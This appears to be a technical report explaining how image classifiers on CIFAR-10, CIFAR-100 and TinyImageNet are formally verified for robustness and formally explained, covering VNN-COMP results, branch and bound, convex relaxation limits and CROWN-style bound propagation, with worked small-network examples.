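# Formal verification and formal explanation of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet

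## What does it mean to verify or explain an image classifier's decision?

Formal verification of neural networks means trying to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as intended on every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tried. For image classifiers, the usual question is whether a small change to a picture can change the label the network assigns to it. This matters because an attacker can often find a change too faint for a person to notice that turns a correct label into a wrong one. Formal explanation uses the same kind of proof to find which pixels of a given picture are enough, on their own, to fix the network's answer.

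Researchers can verify and explain the decisions of very small networks fairly easily. They measure progress on larger networks mostly with public datasets of small colour photographs. This report covers three of these datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

### From pixels to a provable statement

An image classifier is a function that takes the colour values of an image's pixels and returns one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, so the input is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

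In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma and Urban (2026) build this function from two kinds of layer. An affine layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants. A convolutional layer is an affine layer that applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) layer replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The ReLUs make the network compute different affine functions in different regions of the input space, depending on which ReLUs output zero. Without them, the whole network would be a single affine function, and verifying it would be easy.

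The set of allowed changes is defined by the perturbation radius, written ε (epsilon), which is the most that any single colour value may move. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, one step is 1/255. Changes within a radius of 1/255 are invisible to the eye, but each of the 3,072 values may independently move one step down, one step up or not at all. This gives up to 3 to the power 3,072 different images, a number with more than 1,400 digits and too many to test one by one. Verifiers cover even more images than these, because they also allow the fractional values in between.

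A network is locally robust at an image x if every image within the radius gets the same predicted class as x. Call that class c. For each rival class i, the margin is the score of c minus the score of i, and c wins as long as all the margins are positive. So the statement to prove is

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\;\min_{i \neq c}\;\bigl(f_c(x') - f_i(x')\bigr) > 0 .$$

This means the margin is above zero even for the allowed image x′ and the rival class that make it smallest. The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single value. On CIFAR-100, each image has 99 rival classes to rule out.

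Robustness is a property of a network on a single image, so a proof for one photograph of a frog does not apply to any other photograph. It concerns the predicted class, whether or not that class is correct, so a network that classifies the frog as a truck can still be robust on that image.

### Proved, refuted or unknown

The field has held an annual contest, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) defines an instance as a property, a network and a time limit. The contest's file format states the property by describing a counterexample, which is an allowed image for which some other class scores highest. A verifier either reports that no such image exists, which proves robustness, or produces a counterexample, or returns "unknown".

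A verifier answers "unknown" when it has neither proved robustness nor found a counterexample. To prove robustness, it computes a lower bound, a number that the smallest margin cannot fall below, and the proof is complete if that number is positive. Suppose the smallest margin is actually 0.4. A rough calculation might give a lower bound of −1.2, which does not prove that the network is robust, even though it is. A more careful calculation might give 0.1, which does. A negative bound also does not prove that a counterexample exists. To prove that, the verifier needs an actual image, which usually comes from a separate search and which anyone can check by running the network on it once.

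A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. SobolBox, one of the 2026 contest entries, is not sound. It evaluates the network at many sampled images, refines the most extreme results, and reports robustness if the range of outputs it has seen contains no violation. The samples may miss the worst case, so these verdicts are "high-confidence but unsound", in the tool's own description. Ladner and colleagues report that the contest awards 10 points for a correct verdict and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong verdict.

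A verifier is incomplete if it can fail to prove a property that is true. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the same contest, is incomplete because it searches for a counterexample, tries two increasingly careful bound calculations, and returns "unknown" if neither suffices. A complete verifier would then split the undecided question into cases and bound each one separately until it had proved every case or found a counterexample, a procedure known as branch and bound. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, is a complete verifier. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), it will return a true or false result on ReLU networks "given enough time".

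Verification is NP-hard, and the time a complete verifier needs can grow exponentially in the worst case. In practice everyone sets a time limit, and even a complete verifier returns "unknown" when it reaches that limit. De Palma and Urban therefore argue that definitions that assume a complete verifier are unrealistic for modern networks.

The 2026 contest report gives some idea of how often verifiers run out of time. For a new benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier which went on to win the contest, on 60,000 robustness questions about six CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet classifiers. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, it ran out of time on 2,994 of them, about 5%, even though Kaulen had trained the classifiers to be easy to verify. For one classifier, the share was 14.33%.

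### Three accuracies and a fourth that nobody can measure

Papers in this field report several kinds of accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which a given attack fails to find a counterexample. Verified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at the stated radius.

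What one would really like to know is the true robust accuracy: the share of images that the network gets right and on which it is in fact locally robust. For networks of any size this is usually out of reach, but the other figures enclose it. An attack may overlook a counterexample, so accuracy under attack can only be too high. A sound verifier may fail to find a proof, so verified accuracy can only be too low. Hence

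verified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy.

*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists all three measurable figures for a family of residual networks, which are convolutional networks with shortcuts that carry a signal past a group of layers. The radius is 1/255. The attack is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error and moves them back whenever they leave the allowed range. It ran for 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points. The verifier is CROWN, a fast incomplete method.

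| Network | Clean | Under attack | Verified (CROWN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, medium | 54.57% | 40.42% | 29.08% |
| CIFAR-100, large | 53.24% | 39.31% | 29.89% |
| TinyImageNet, medium | 35.04% | 21.85% | 13.51% |

The true robust accuracy of the TinyImageNet network therefore lies somewhere between 13.51% and 21.85%. For the remaining 8.34% of test images, the attack found no adversarial example, but CROWN could not prove that none exists. In the two CIFAR-100 rows, the medium network looks slightly better under attack and the large one looks slightly better under verification, but their intervals overlap too much to determine which is more robust.

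Verified accuracy thus depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network. Kaulen's timeouts show the same dependence with a much stronger tool. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, Ladner and colleagues report 66.04% verified accuracy for a seven-layer convolutional network and only 60.28% for a wider version of it. But α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.58% of the images for the narrow network and on 14.33% for the wide one. If the networks were robust on all of those images, the figures would be 72.62% and 74.61%, and the wide network would score higher. That is not very likely, but the wide network's score may be lower partly because it is harder to verify.

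### Explanations that come with a guarantee

A formal explanation of a prediction is a set of pixels whose values, when fixed, guarantee that the predicted class stays the same however the other pixels change within the perturbation radius. It is minimal if removing any one pixel from the set breaks the guarantee.

The more familiar way to explain an image classifier's decision is a heat map, which colours each pixel by its estimated influence, often taken from the gradient of the class score. A heat map may be informative, but it has no formal guarantee, so someone could hold the hundred brightest pixels fixed, alter the others slightly, and get a different class. De Palma and Urban distinguish verified explanations, which have rigorous guarantees, from heuristic or gradient-based methods that lack them.

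The guarantee is local robustness with some of the pixels held fixed. A verifier can therefore check any proposed explanation, and an explainer is a procedure for choosing which sets of pixels to check. The definition allows two trivial explanations. The full set of pixels always qualifies, because fixing every pixel leaves the image unchanged. The empty set qualifies if the network is locally robust with every pixel free, but it tells the user nothing about which parts of the image matter.

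Explanations therefore only become interesting at radii where plain robustness fails. This is one reason why radii in the two literatures can differ so much. The opening illustration in De Palma and Urban explains the classification of a handwritten digit at a radius of 0.25, or nearly 64/255, whereas the radius for the networks in the table above was 1/255. The guarantee is also relative to the radius. A set of pixels that suffices at 2/255 may not suffice at 8/255, because the larger changes allowed to the remaining pixels could alter the classification.

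### The three image collections

CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 pixel colour images in 10 classes, such as airplanes and cars, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. TinyImageNet is a cut-down version of ImageNet, with 200 classes, 100,000 training images and 10,000 validation images, each 64 by 64 pixels. The figures for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet come from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), which, like most work on training networks for verifiability, reports its TinyImageNet results on the validation images.

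Verification researchers use these datasets partly out of habit, since new results need to be compared with earlier ones. In 2022, the α,β-CROWN team proposed the two harder ones, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, for the contest to test how well verifiers scale. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, the team chose them because they have more inputs and more classes than most existing benchmarks. Both are still far from the scale of ordinary computer vision. The contest also has a benchmark with full-size ImageNet pictures, which have 150,528 input values each, and some of its verification problems allow only a single pixel to change.

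The contest's TinyImageNet network very probably works on cropped images. The contest's description gives the input dimensions as 64 × 64 × 3, or 12,288 values, which is the size of a full image. But the overview tables in both Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues list 9,408 inputs, which equals 56 × 56 × 3. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), the paper behind the software library that α,β-CROWN is built on, reports training on random 56 by 56 sections of TinyImageNet images and testing on the central one. This evidence is circumstantial, because the paper predates the contest network and does not describe it.

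*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) instead pads the training images slightly and then crops them back to the full 64 by 64. Verified accuracies on TinyImageNet may therefore refer to inputs of different sizes, which is worth checking before comparing them.

### A sense of scale

Much early work on verification concerned ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has only five inputs and 300 neurons in six layers, yet the original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. By comparison, the 2026 contest allows 116 seconds per question. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that contest networks and properties grew every year from 2020 to 2022. The TinyImageNet network in the table above has 172,296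 ReLUs, more than 570 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, and nearly 1,900 times as many inputs. The large CIFAR-100 network has fewer inputs (3,072) but more ReLUs (286,820).

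## Why does exact verification become so expensive at this size?

Exact verification takes so much computation because of unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can be either positive or negative within the allowed changes to the image. A ReLU network with no unstable ReLUs would be easy to verify because it would be a single affine function over those changes. A network with two can be verified by hand, and it already shows most of the difficulties that arise with 200,000.

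### A network with two neurons

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Two hidden neurons compute

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

and the margin is 2.5 − h₁ − h₂.

The network is robust. When x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both positive, h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one of them is positive, h₁ + h₂ equals that one, which is also at most 2. So the smallest margin is 0.5. But this argument requires checking every combination of signs, which takes too much computation on a large network, so a verifier tries a less demanding method first.

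The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value of each neuron separately. Since x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and so does h₂. If both were 2, the margin would be −1.5, so this lower bound does not prove that the margin stays positive. But the two neurons cannot both reach 2, because h₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. Interval arithmetic does not account for this because it does not record how each neuron depends on x₂.

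Linear bound propagation does record it. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line z/2 + 1, which meets it at both ends. Putting this line in place of each ReLU gives

$$h_1+h_2\;\le\;\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1+\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1\;=\;x_1+2\;\le\;3 .$$

The x₂ terms cancel, and the lower bound on the margin improves to −0.5, which is still negative and so does not settle the question. The line is too high in the middle of the range. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, both neurons output 1, but the line gives an upper bound of 1.5 for each.

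The verifier can now split the question into cases by the sign of x₁ + x₂.

| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No split | −0.5 | open |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 0.5 | proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | −0.5 | open |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 0.5 | proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 0.5 | proved |

If x₁ + x₂ is negative, h₁ is zero and h₂ is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, but h₂ is still bounded above only by its line. Their sum can then be as large as 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which reaches 3 when both inputs are 1, so the bound on the margin stays at −0.5. Splitting this case again, on the sign of x₁ − x₂, makes h₂ exact too. The margin is then 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂) when x₁ − x₂ is negative and 2.5 − 2x₁ when it is positive, and neither can fall below 0.5. The three proved cases cover every allowed input, so the network is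 robust.

### From two neurons to k

This method is called branch and bound, and *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a loop over a list of open cases. The verifier takes a case from the list, splits it, and computes a lower bound for each part. It discards the parts whose bound is positive and puts the others back on the list. It stops when the list is empty, which proves the property, or when it finds an actual input with a negative margin, which refutes it.

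The loop must end, because once a case fixes the sign of every unstable ReLU, the network is affine there and the bound is exact. With k unstable ReLUs, there are up to 2ᵏ such cases. The example has k = 2 and so four sign combinations, but the verifier needed only three cases, because the half with h₁ = 0 was settled without splitting on h₂. Complete verification depends on savings like this. There was no such saving in the other half, where fixing the sign of x₁ + x₂ did not change the bound.

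On a large network, the verifier may have to fix dozens of signs before a bound turns positive. Suppose a graphics processor (GPU) can bound 2,000 cases per second. Splitting every case 20 levels deep produces about a million cases at the bottom, which take about nine minutes to bound. Splitting 30 levels deep produces about a billion, which take about six days.

### Could a cleverer algorithm avoid the cases?

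Probably not for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete by showing that a ReLU network can encode any instance of 3-SAT. This is a classic problem in logic, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of the form "A or B or not C". Write true as 1 and false as 0, and let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the values of the three terms in a clause. Then

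$$y = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. A final neuron adds up the y's of all n clauses. Its output can reach n only if some assignment satisfies every clause at once. Network inputs vary continuously, so the construction also needs extra ReLUs to keep each input close to 0 or 1.

A fast verifier that worked on all ReLU networks could therefore also quickly solve 3-SAT and thousands of other problems that have no known fast solver. But the proof concerns the worst case and uses networks built to encode a formula. It doesn't show how hard trained image classifiers are to verify, so researchers have had to find that out by experiment.

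### How the early solvers stalled

Researchers began with general-purpose tools. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines a search over logical cases with a procedure for checking the arithmetic in each. A mixed-integer solver optimises a linear expression in which some variables can only take whole-number values, here 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues put eight simple questions about the small ACAS Xu aircraft networks to four SMT solvers and to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, with a limit of four hours per question. Two of the SMT solvers answered none, and the other two answered two each. Gurobi answered three in about a second each and timed out on the rest. According to its logs, the three it answered were the ones where it could avoid splitting the problem into cases.

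Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. To postpone splitting, it starts from a set of neuron values that may violate some of the constraints, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the signs of all the others. Even so, one safety property took about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours across 41 of the networks, and the solver timed out on four more. Solving time also rose sharply with the radius. For one test point, Reluplex proved robustness in 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, in 1,331 seconds at 0.05, and in 14,560 seconds at 0.1.

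Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, got much further with a mixed-integer solver. Their encoding gives each unstable ReLU a switch a, which is 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output h must satisfy

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\,a,\qquad h\le z-l\,(1-a).$$

Setting the switch a to 0 forces the ReLU's output h to be 0, and setting a to 1 forces h to equal the input z. A ReLU needs no switch if it is stable, meaning that the sign of its input is fixed. To find the stable ReLUs, the program first computes rough bounds on every neuron, then refines them only where this might settle the sign. On MNIST handwritten digits, the program was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

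In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues verified a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Verification took 15 seconds per image on average, and the solver hit its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images. However, the network had been trained to be provable and misclassified 72.93% of the unaltered test images, so this result does not show that exact verification is practical for networks of this size in general.

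Networks with ordinary training were harder to verify. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) ran the same mixed-integer verifier on a normally trained MNIST network with just 200 hidden neurons, allowing an hour per image. The verifier left 3.3% of the test images undecided at a radius of 0.02, 28.2% at 0.03 and 40.7% at 0.05.

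### Why unstable neurons matter more than parameters

Because a parameter is a fixed number, adding one to a network adds a few multiplications to each bound calculation. Adding an unstable ReLU can double the number of cases, while a stable ReLU adds none because it either always outputs zero or always passes its input through.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to the number of ReLUs. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban tested a fully connected network with 157,000 parameters and only 100 ReLUs, and a three-layer convolutional network with 218,000 parameters and 24,600 ReLUs. The convolutional network has far more ReLUs because it applies the same few weights at every position in the image, and each position gets its own ReLU. Their largest network, a seven-layer convolutional classifier called CNN-7, has 17.2 million parameters and, on CIFAR-10, about 230,000 ReLUs. If all were unstable,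 the number of sign combinations would have more than 69,000 digits.

Most ReLUs are usually stable. Whether a particular ReLU is stable depends on the weights, the image and the radius. If x₁ in the two-neuron example ranged only from 0.4 to 0.8, and x₂ from −0.2 to 0.2, both neurons would always have positive inputs. The margin would be exactly 2.5 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.9, and the proof wouldn't have to be split into cases.

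Tjeng and colleagues measured how much this matters on MNIST at a radius of 0.1:

| Network | All ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (mean) | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained for provability | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, trained on attacked images | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 s |
| Large convolutional, trained for provability | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 s |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 500 | 298 | 312.4 s |

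The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture and number of parameters, but one took nearly 39 times as long to verify as the other. The large convolutional network has almost a hundred times as many ReLUs as the fully connected one, yet it was nearly seven times faster to verify. Other work also attributes slow verification to ReLUs of unstable sign. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) names them as the main thing that slows the mixed-integer solver, and *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the solver's complexity as exponential in their number.

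The fully connected network was the slowest of the four to verify, even though it had fewer unstable ReLUs than two of the others, so the number of unstable ReLUs does not fully explain the verification time. A quick bound ruled out about seven of the nine rival classes for the large convolutional network but none for the fully connected one, which may partly explain why it was slowest.

In the large convolutional network, 0.65% of the ReLUs were unstable. The same share of CNN-7's ReLUs would be about 1,500. This is only a rough illustration because the share varies with the network, the dataset and the radius, but it suggests why these networks are hard but not hopeless to verify. 2 to the power 1,500 is far too many cases to enumerate, so success depends on how early the bounds become good enough to discard them. Training can lower the number of unstable neurons, but doing so reduces accuracy,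 as a later section discusses.

### Errors that feed on themselves

Good bounds are hard to get in a deep network because loose bounds in one layer can make neurons in the next layer appear unstable, which loosens the later bounds further. Suppose the two-neuron network had a second layer with a neuron that computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 2). Since h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2, this neuron always outputs zero. But the linear bounds allow h₁ + h₂ to reach 3, so the neuron's input appears to range from −2 to 1, and the verifier has to treat it as unstable. It then puts a line over this ReLU as well, which allows outputs of up to 1, and uses that looser range to compute the next layer's bounds.

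Tjeng and colleagues' solver could find the exact distance to the nearest counterexample on small MNIST networks. The largest radius that incomplete verifiers could prove robust was less than half that distance, and the gap widened as the networks got deeper.

### The convex relaxation barrier

One way to try to close this gap is to use better linear constraints. Around 2018, several groups published incomplete verifiers that replaced each ReLU with such constraints. They differed in which constraints they chose and how carefully they solved the resulting problem. Salman and colleagues studied how good any method of this kind could become.

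For a single ReLU with a known input range, the tightest convex region containing its graph is a triangle. Its lower sides are the ReLU itself, and its upper side is the line from the example. Letting the switch a in the mixed-integer encoding take any value between 0 and 1 produces the same triangle. Salman and colleagues proved that no verifier in this family, including those that work on the mathematical dual of the problem, can beat the bound obtained by using the full triangle for every neuron and solving the resulting problem exactly. They then computed this bound, which took more than 22 CPU-years on 1,000 processor nodes.

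The best triangle bound was not much better than the fast approximations. On an MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons, trained on attacked images, the fast method failed to prove robustness for 71.34% of the test images at a radius of 0.1. The best triangle bound reduced this to 61.59%, and the mixed-integer verifier reduced it to 34.37%, even with a time limit. So for at least 27% of the images, the network was robust but no method in the triangle bound's family could prove it.

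The evidence on CIFAR-10 is less direct. The provable radii were 1.5 to 2 times smaller than the radii at which an attack succeeded, but some of that gap may exist because the attacks missed closer counterexamples. The comparison covered only ten images because each one took so much computation.

The same barrier applies to the two-neuron example. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the values h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 satisfy both triangles, so no method that treats each ReLU as a triangle can improve on the bound of −0.5 without splitting. This is because the triangle for h₁ depends only on the sum x₁ + x₂, not on the individual values of x₁ and x₂.

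*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier by using the neuron's separate inputs. In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so h₁ can never exceed 1 + x₂ and h₂ can never exceed 1 − x₂. Adding these bounds gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 and a margin of at least 0.5, without splitting into cases.

The barrier therefore limits only one family of verification methods. In practice, it meant that improving the triangle bounds would not be enough, and that verifiers needed branching, richer constraints, or both. Richer constraints also have a limit because, as the 2020 paper points out, finding the tightest relaxation of an entire network is as hard as verifying it.

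### The price of a single bound

Branch and bound may need to bound the margin thousands of times, and on a CIFAR-10 network even one bound takes a lot of computation. To draw the line over a ReLU, the verifier needs the range of the ReLU's input, so it must compute a lower and an upper bound for every hidden neuron before it can bound the margin, as *Fast and Complete* (2020) notes. Early verifiers computed these neuron bounds with linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear expression under linear constraints. For CNN-7, solving a separate linear program for each bound would require about 460,000 programs, and the program for a neuron in a late layer includes all the earlier layers.

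Linear bound propagation avoids the solver. It starts from the neuron being bounded and works backwards one layer at a time, replacing each ReLU with a line, until it has an expression that depends only on the pixels. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that state-of-the-art verifiers built on this method can be 100 to 1,000 times faster than an off-the-shelf solver. But every layer needs its own backward pass through all the earlier ones, so the time grows with the square of the number of layers.

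Splitting a ReLU can also narrow the ranges of other neurons, and recomputing those ranges would improve the bounds. Bunel and colleagues found that this helps, but that updating only some of the layers is sometimes enough. De Palma and colleagues compute the ranges of hidden neurons only once, before any splitting, which is faster but gives looser bounds.

Each additional class adds a margin to bound, so the number of margins rises from 9 on CIFAR-10 to 99 on CIFAR-100 and 199 on TinyImageNet. All margins share the same hidden-layer ranges, so the total work does not grow 22-fold from CIFAR-10 to TinyImageNet. But any margin whose lower bound remains negative may need its own branching, and the verifier must show that every margin is positive to prove robustness.

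**More inputs make exact verification harder.** With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs. Halving every range shrinks all the neuron ranges and produces only 32 boxes, but with 3,072 inputs it would produce 2^3072. Extra inputs also loosen the bounds. Bound propagation expresses a neuron as a weighted sum of pixel values, which can move by the radius times the total of the weights' absolute values, because the worst case shifts every pixel in the most harmful direction at once. A neuron that depends on more pixels therefore tends to have a wider range and is more likely to be unstable.

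The backward pass can take a lot of memory because it stores one coefficient for each pair of a neuron being bounded and a neuron in the layer it has reached. A convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid has 65,536 neurons, so there are 4.3 billion pairs between two such layers. Storing every coefficient at four bytes each takes about 17 gigabytes. On a 64 by 64 grid, the size of a full TinyImageNet picture, each layer has four times as many neurons, so there are 16 times as many pairs and the coefficients take about 275 gigabytes.

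In practice a program can often store much less, because a neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the previous layer. Most of the coefficients are therefore zero, although the patches grow as the pass goes further back. Branching increases memory use because a GPU is only efficient when it works on many cases at once. De Palma and colleagues process up to 2,000 at a time, and storing a single number per ReLU for each of these would take 1.8 gigabytes on CNN-7. When memory runs out, the verifier has to use smaller batches and processes fewer cases before its time limit.

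## How do current verifiers handle residual networks?

The strongest verifiers for networks of this size combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound and run both on a GPU. α,β-CROWN, maintained by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, is the most successful. It combines several successive methods, with each later one addressing a weakness of the earlier ones.

A small network shows what each method adds. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, work through a network with two inputs, where x₁ lies between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1. The centre of this box is (0.5, −0.5) and the radius is 1.5. Two hidden neurons receive

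$$z_1 = x_1 - 7x_2 + 6,\qquad z_2 = 5x_1 - x_2 - 7$$

and output h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂). Take the margin to be 2 + h₁ − h₂, where the 2 is an addition to the original example that makes the network robust. The smallest margin is then 1, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1.

### CROWN: from the margin back to the pixels

CROWN is the basic linear bound propagation method. In the example, z₁ lies between −2 and 22 and z₂ between −13 and 5, so both neurons are unstable.

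The pass starts from the margin and looks at the sign of each neuron's coefficient. The aim is a lower bound, so h₁, which has coefficient +1, needs a line below it, while h₂, which has coefficient −1, needs a line above it. For a ReLU whose input lies between l and u, the two lines are

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1 .$$

The upper line is the one from the earlier two-neuron example, where both coefficients were negative and the verifier never needed a lower line. The lower line may have any slope α from 0 to 1. With α = 1, substituting the lines and then the formulas for z₁ and z₂ gives

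$$2+h_1-h_2\;\ge\;2+z_1-\tfrac{5}{18}(z_2+13)\;=\;-0.389\,x_1-6.722\,x_2+6.333 .$$

The right-hand side is a linear function a·x + b of the inputs. Over a box with centre x₀ and radius ε, its minimum is exactly

$$a\cdot x_0+b-\epsilon\sum_j|a_j| ,$$

where the last term is the worst-case shift described earlier. Here the minimum is 9.5 − 1.5 × 7.111, or −1.17. The true minimum is 1, so the bound is too low to prove anything.

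On a deeper network, the verifier repeats the middle step once per layer. Zhang and colleagues describe the result of each step as an inequality of the form "margin ≥ a·h + c", where h stands for the outputs of the layer the verifier has reached.

Skip connections fit into this scheme without any new approximation. A residual block outputs y = h + F(h), where F is a short stack of convolutional layers and the shortcut carries h unchanged. If the margin depends on y through coefficients a, then a·y = a·h + a·F(h). The verifier propagates a back through F to get new coefficients a′ on h, adds the shortcut's coefficients a, and continues backward from a + a′. The only complication is that the verifier must collect the coefficients from every path out of a layer before it moves further back.

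When a shortcut adds h to F(h) to give y, adding coefficients can give tighter bounds than adding ranges. Suppose h lies between −1 and 1 and F(h) = −0.5h. Adding the ranges gives −1.5 to 1.5 for y, while adding the coefficients gives y = 0.5h and therefore the exact range, −0.5 to 0.5. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the software library behind α,β-CROWN applies bound propagation to general computation graphs, including residual connections, pooling layers and Transformers. So the shortcuts themselves don't make a residual network hard to verify.

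### Tuning the slopes and enforcing the splits

In the example, a lower slope of α = 0 would have given a bound of −3 instead of −1.17. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a bad choice can prevent a proof but can't produce a false one. α-CROWN therefore adjusts the slope for each unstable neuron by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. It can also tune the slopes used to compute the ranges of hidden neurons.

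Each step of the tuning needs another pass through the network and a gradient. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 steps for a set of CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks. Even perfect slopes cannot improve on the triangle bound, which is −1.17 in the example, so the verifier has to split.

A plain split may not tighten the bound. Suppose the verifier splits on the sign of z₁ and takes the case z₁ ≤ 0. Then h₁ is zero and the margin is 2 − h₂. With the upper line in place of h₂, the margin's lowest value over the box is −3, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2. But z₁ equals 22 at that point, so the point is outside this case. The backward pass still minimizes over the whole box, without requiring z₁ ≤ 0. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying neural networks that control physical systems, gives this as the reason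 a split may not help.

β-CROWN corrects this with a multiplier. It chooses a number β ≥ 0 and adds β·z₁ to the margin before minimising. Within the case, z₁ is negative or zero, so the addition can only lower the margin, and the minimum of the sum is still a valid lower bound. Outside the case, z₁ is positive and the addition raises the value, which makes the irrelevant points less harmful. With β = 1.39, the best choice, the bound rises from −3 to −0.78. The method needs one extra number per split, which the verifier tunes together with the slopes, so it adds little to the cost of a pass.

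### Which neuron to split, and how many cases at once

The order in which a verifier splits neurons matters a lot. One widely used score, which Zhou, Chavez and colleagues take from the branch-and-bound work of Bunel and colleagues, estimates how much error a neuron's upper line contributes to the bound. At z = 0 the ReLU outputs zero, but the upper line has height −lu/(u − l). If the neuron's coefficient is negative, the score is this height times the coefficient's absolute value. Otherwise, the score is zero.

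In the example, neuron 2 scores 13 × 5/18 = 3.61 and neuron 1 scores zero. Splitting on neuron 2 first resolves both cases, with bounds of 2 and 1. Splitting on neuron 1 first leaves both cases unresolved, with bounds of −0.78 and −1.17, and the verifier ends up with four cases. Zhang and colleagues and Zhou, Brix and colleagues use a more careful rule called filtered smart branching, which shortlists neurons using scores that take little compute, then computes quick bounds for those neurons.

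A bound calculation of this kind consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications and convolutions, so a GPU can process a large batch of cases together. Zhang and colleagues compare several verifiers on a small CIFAR-10 network from the 2020 contest, with a time limit of one hour per instance. Bunel and colleagues' program, which calls a linear programming solver for each case, handled an average of 1,021 cases in 2,368 seconds and timed out on 36% of the instances. β-CROWN handled 208,018 cases in 118 seconds and timed out on 3%. This is about 1,760 cases a second, compared with one every 2.3 seconds for Bunel and colleagues' program. The hardware also differed, so not all of the speedup is due to the algorithm.

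Better bounds don't help when the network is not robust, and branch and bound may split for a long time before it reaches a case small enough to reveal the counterexample. It makes sense to attack the network first, because a counterexample settles the instance and a failed attack adds only its own running time. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, starts with a simulation-guided search over a fixed number of samples and computes bounds only if the search finds no counterexample.

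### Cuts from a mixed-integer solver

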